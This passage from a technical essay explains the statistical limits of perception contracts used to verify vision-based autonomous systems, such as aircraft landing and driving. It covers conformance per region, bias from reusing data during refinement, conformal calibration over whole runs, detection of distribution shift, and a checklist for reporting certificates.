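An average of 90% can hide much lower conformance in part of the region. If one part supplies 40% of the samples and the rest conforms perfectly, conformance in that part is 75%. A part that supplies 10% of the samples could have no conforming estimates. In the one-dimensional example, the omitted tenth of the samples lay near the edge of the lane, where errors were most dangerous.

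A guarantee for each state separately would be better, but no method can provide one from data alone. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes coverage on average from coverage for a given individual, and notes that the latter cannot be guaranteed exactly without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that, for continuous variables, a method valid for every distribution would have to return a trivial set. For a perception contract, such a set would be too large to prove anything.

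An engineer can obtain guarantees for groups of states or environments. If the certified region is divided into 40 cells and all 40 conformance figures must hold at once with 99.9% confidence, each cell needs 2,120 samples, or 84,800 in total, when each figure may be overstated by up to 5 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 1 point raises the total to about 2.1 million. Li and colleagues show conformance separately for each small cell of light and sun angle, which at least reveals where the contract fits worst.

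### How refinement weakens the statistics

The Hoeffding bound behind the sample sizes assumes that the contract was fixed before anyone drew the test samples, but LearnContract uses the same sample to fit the radius and measure conformance. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the general problem that when model selection and inference use the same data, the hypotheses depend on the data used to test them.

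For a simple contract, fitting alone has little effect. If the radius is the same everywhere and equals the k-th smallest of n distances, it covers a new estimate with an average probability of at least k/(n+1), compared with k/n on the sample. With 40,000 samples, the difference is negligible.

A flexible contract can overfit much more. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a neural network that takes an estimate and returns an ellipsoid meant to contain the true value. The paper's bound on the network's error includes a penalty of 12c·√(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters, N is the number of samples, and c depends on the network and the training loss. With c = 1, ten parameters and 40,000 samples, the penalty is 19 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point would take 14.4 million samples. Testing the finished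 network on separate data avoids the penalty. Sun and colleagues measured an error below 0.2% on a test set for a real quadcopter that looked for its landing pad with a camera.

Selecting environments on the same data can cause a larger error. Suppose there are 1,000 environment cells with 80 images each, and the contract's true conformance is 90% in every cell. Measured conformance will vary between cells by chance. If the engineer keeps the 500 cells with the highest measured conformance, the average on their 40,000 images will be about 92.7%. That is 2.7 points too high, while the Hoeffding formula allows for an overstatement of less than 1 point at this sample size. DaRePC removes environments by the distance between estimate and truth instead of by conformance, so its bias may be smaller, but the variant that reuses one large sample has the same weakness. Drawing new images for every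 fit, as the pseudocode does, prevents this bias.

Even with new images, each fit adds another chance of error. The loop stops at the first contract that passes the safety check, and a contract that is too tight by chance is more likely to pass. If each of 13 fits has a 0.1% chance of overstating conformance by more than the allowance, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 1.3%.

One remedy is to test each round's contract on fresh data and divide δ, the permitted chance of an overstatement, by the number of rounds. For 12 rounds, this raises the test samples needed per round from 34,539 to about 46,963. If the number of rounds is unknown in advance, the engineer can use δ/(k(k+1)) in round k, since these shares never add up to more than δ. Round 13 then needs 60,559 samples.

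A single final test takes less work. The engineer lets the loop finish, draws 34,539 new images from the certified region, and measures the contract's conformance on them. Before that test, the loop can use its own data freely. But if the contract fails, the engineer can't simply adjust it and test it again on the same images.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows how to reuse test data safely by giving the analyst access only through an algorithm that limits what the answers reveal. A refinement loop can apply a simple version of this idea if the test returns only "pass" or "fail" and the loop stops at the first pass. Every earlier test result must then have been a failure, so the training data and the loop's rules determine the whole sequence of contracts in advance. Dividing δ by the maximum number of tests is enough to account for the reuse, and one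 set of about 47,000 images can serve 12 tests. The set must still contain that many images from the environments that remain at the last test.

### Initial states that passed under an earlier contract

Because DaRePC never rechecks initial states that passed early, its certificate can combine a proof about one contract with a conformance figure for another.

Keeping a result from an earlier round without rechecking it against the final contract is harmless if either the final contract lies inside the earlier one or there is full conformance. Suppose the left half of the initial states passed in round 3. With full conformance, the round 3 contract contained every estimate that the module makes in the environments covered at that time, and those include all the final environments. The real system is therefore safe in the final environments when it starts in the left half, although nobody has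 proved safety under the final contract there.

A contract that contains only 90% of the estimates need not satisfy either condition. Suppose the module places the aircraft 1 metre too far left in 60% of the environments and is accurate in the other 40%, with a little scatter in both. The regression puts the centre of the contract 0.6 metres to the left. The biased estimates lie about 0.4 metres from this centre and the accurate ones about 0.6 metres, so the 10% of estimates outside the radius are all accurate ones. The next refinement drops the biased environments because their estimates are furthest from the truth. In the environments that remain, the old contract contains only 75% of the estimates.

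For any initial states that passed under the old contract, the safety proof depends on a condition that now fails for a quarter of the estimates. The refitted contract is centred on the truth and describes the remaining environments well, but it extends beyond the old one, and DaRePC hasn't checked those initial states against it.

The engineer can close this gap by rerunning the reachability check with the final contract for every group that passed early. After 12 refinements there are 13 groups, and at least two have already passed with the final contract, so at most 11 checks remain. If one fails, the engineer can split that group further without dropping more environments, or keep its earlier contract and measure how well that contract conforms in the final environments. In the landing study, Li and colleagues computed the reachable sets from the whole starting window with the final contract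 and found them inside R, so their result doesn't depend on an outdated check.

### Counterexamples are conditional too

The proof that DaRePC's counterexamples are real also assumes full conformance. If some estimates fall outside M, the real aircraft can be outside the computed set and possibly inside R. The omitted estimates may be the accurate ones, as in the example above, in which case the contract predicts a failure that the real module would avoid.

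Testing supports the landing study's counterexample well, because all 30 simulations from that group of initial states left R. With 95% confidence, at least 90.5% of such runs fail. This is a strong reason to exclude those initial states or change the controller, but it doesn't show that every run from them fails. Without the simulations, the engineer would know only that a run fails if all its estimates obey M.

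### Bounds that hold for a whole run

Newer methods calibrate the error bound on complete runs, so the measured bound applies to whole runs, as the proof requires. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of past errors to bound a future one. The method assumes no particular error distribution, but the past and future runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs of the same system in the same conditions meet this requirement.

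Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into regions, using one set of recorded runs.
2. In a separate set of N runs, find the largest perception error that each run makes in each region.
3. Choose a permitted failure probability α for the whole run, and give each of the m regions an equal share. The error bound for a region is the value at rank (N+1)(1 − α/m), rounded up, when its N errors are in ascending order.
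4. Compute reachable sets with these bounds as the worst-case errors.

The probability that a new run breaks the bound in at least one region is then at most α, so the run stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if errors within a run depend on each other, because each run counts as a single sample.

Waite and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill and estimates its position from an image. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They divided α = 5% among seven regions, so each bound is the tenth-largest of 1,500 errors. A finite bound requires at least 139 calibration runs with this division, but would require at least 1,799 if α were divided among the 90 time steps.

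The regions also made the proof much tighter. The widest reachable set spanned 0.94 on a track 1.8 units long when one error bound covered all states, but only 0.115 with seven optimised regions. An earlier conformal method, whose bounds vary with time instead of state, gave 0.225. In the extended study by Geng and colleagues, where regions can have unequal shares of α, between 94.7% and 96.1% of the test runs stayed within the bounds, close to the 95% target.

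An engineer could give a DaRePC contract a guarantee of the same kind. For each of N new landings, the engineer would record the largest ratio between an estimate's distance from the centre of M(x) and the contract's radius in that state. The engineer would then multiply the radius everywhere by one of these ratios, chosen by its rank. For a 95% guarantee with 30 landings, that is the largest ratio. If the enlarged contract still passes the reachability check, a new landing is safe with probability at least 95%. If it fails, the engineer has to refine the contract and then calibrate it on another set of new landings.

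This 95% is an average over possible sets of 30 calibration landings. For the particular 30 that the engineer drew, the engineer can only be 95% confident that the probability is at least 90.5%, the same limit as for 30 safe runs. More calibration landings bring the two figures closer. The guarantee is also an average over landings. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which also treats a complete error trajectory as one sample, notes that its bound holds over runs in general, not for a particular state or trajectory.

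The calibration runs must use the same controller as the deployed system. A perception contract appears only in the proof, so enlarging it doesn't change how the aircraft flies. But if the controller itself uses the calibrated bound, changing the bound can change how the system behaves. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a study of power grids, collects its calibration data without a safety margin and then runs the controller with one. The deployed loop therefore behaves differently from the loop that produced the data, and its behaviour depends on the calibration set.

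### Testing the claim in a new environment

All these figures depend on the deployed system encountering states and environments from the same distribution as the samples. Li and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their guarantees and call for ways to detect changes in the distribution.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* separates the safety claim from whether that claim still applies. Its model divides the state space into tiles and, for each tile, uses sampled estimates to bound the probability of every possible estimate. A model checker then takes the worst probabilities within those bounds and computes the chance that a run meets its requirement.

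In one study, a simulated agent has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile, the method proves a success probability of at least 69% from the starting corner, at a nominal confidence of 95%. The bound is cautious, since the agent succeeded in all of its test runs. The confidence is only nominal because the published algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates in a tile but not among the tiles. The ranges would have to be wider for all 576 tiles to be right at once with 95% confidence.

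To test the model in a new environment, the method collects new runs there and calculates, for each tile, the probability that the new estimate frequencies lie within the old ranges. The overall score is the median over all tiles. In four tests without change, the score was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with a strong bias in the estimates, it was 0, and the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

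The score therefore detects large changes. The study excluded smaller ones because it was unclear whether they were outside the model. A median can also stay high when almost half the tiles no longer fit, and these might be the tiles next to the barrier. Taking the lowest score would be safer, but tiles with few samples would then dominate the result. An engineer moving a landing system to a new airport would do better to check the tiles near the edge of the safe region separately.

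### What happens when conformance fails at runtime

Miao and colleagues' experiments show directly what non-conformance can do, because their runtime correction relies on a bound fitted to data. They tested 54 driving scenarios, combining three roads, six weather settings and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it used exact measurements, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios when it used its camera-based perception module. The correction restored safety in 33 of the other 45 and added an average of only 2.8% to the driving time.

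On data from new scenarios, the bound contained the true state 91.2% of the time. All 12 runs that remained unsafe had misses, but Miao and colleagues don't report whether the 33 successful runs did too. With a miss rate of almost 9%, many of them probably did, so a miss alone doesn't explain why a run failed.

Safety after the correction depended heavily on the controller. All three controllers used the same bound, but one was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in only 6. Conformance per sample would not have predicted these differences. Different controllers take the car to different states, where the module may miss more or less often, and they can also differ in how well they recover from a miss.

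Their safety theorem also assumes that any control action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. For steering, a risk measure based only on distance from the lane centre doesn't satisfy this. A car 1.5 metres left of the centre is at more risk than one 1.4 metres right of it, but steering right, which is safe from the first position, would endanger a car in the second. Some of the 12 failures could therefore have had more than one cause.

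### What a report of a run should state

A reader can judge a certificate only if the report gives the conditions of the proof and the evidence for them. It should include:

- **The claim.** Give the initial states, environments, safety requirement and time horizon. List the environments as cells if their shape is irregular.
- **The system.** Name the versions of the perception module, controller and dynamics model, and say whether the images came from a simulator or a real camera.
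- **The proof.** Say which contract proved which group of initial states, whether all groups passed with the final contract, and what numerical tolerance the solver used.
- **The fitted region.** Give the states on which the contract was fitted, and confirm that the reachable sets or the invariant stay inside them.
- **The conformance test.** Give the sampling distribution, the number of samples, the allowance ε and the confidence level. State whether the loop had used any of these samples before, and how many contracts it tested on them.
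- **The worst cell.** Report the lowest conformance in any group of states or environments, with its sample size, beside the average.
- **Whole runs.** Give the number of test runs, and how many had no miss, stayed in the reachable set and stayed in R.
- **What the loop dropped.** List the excluded initial states and environments, the number of rounds, and how often the real system failed there in a replay.
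- **Counterexamples.** State whether each one is a prediction from the contract or a failure that the real loop reproduced.
- **Deployment.** Explain how the operator will recognise conditions outside the certified region, and which changes to the system or its surroundings require a new test.
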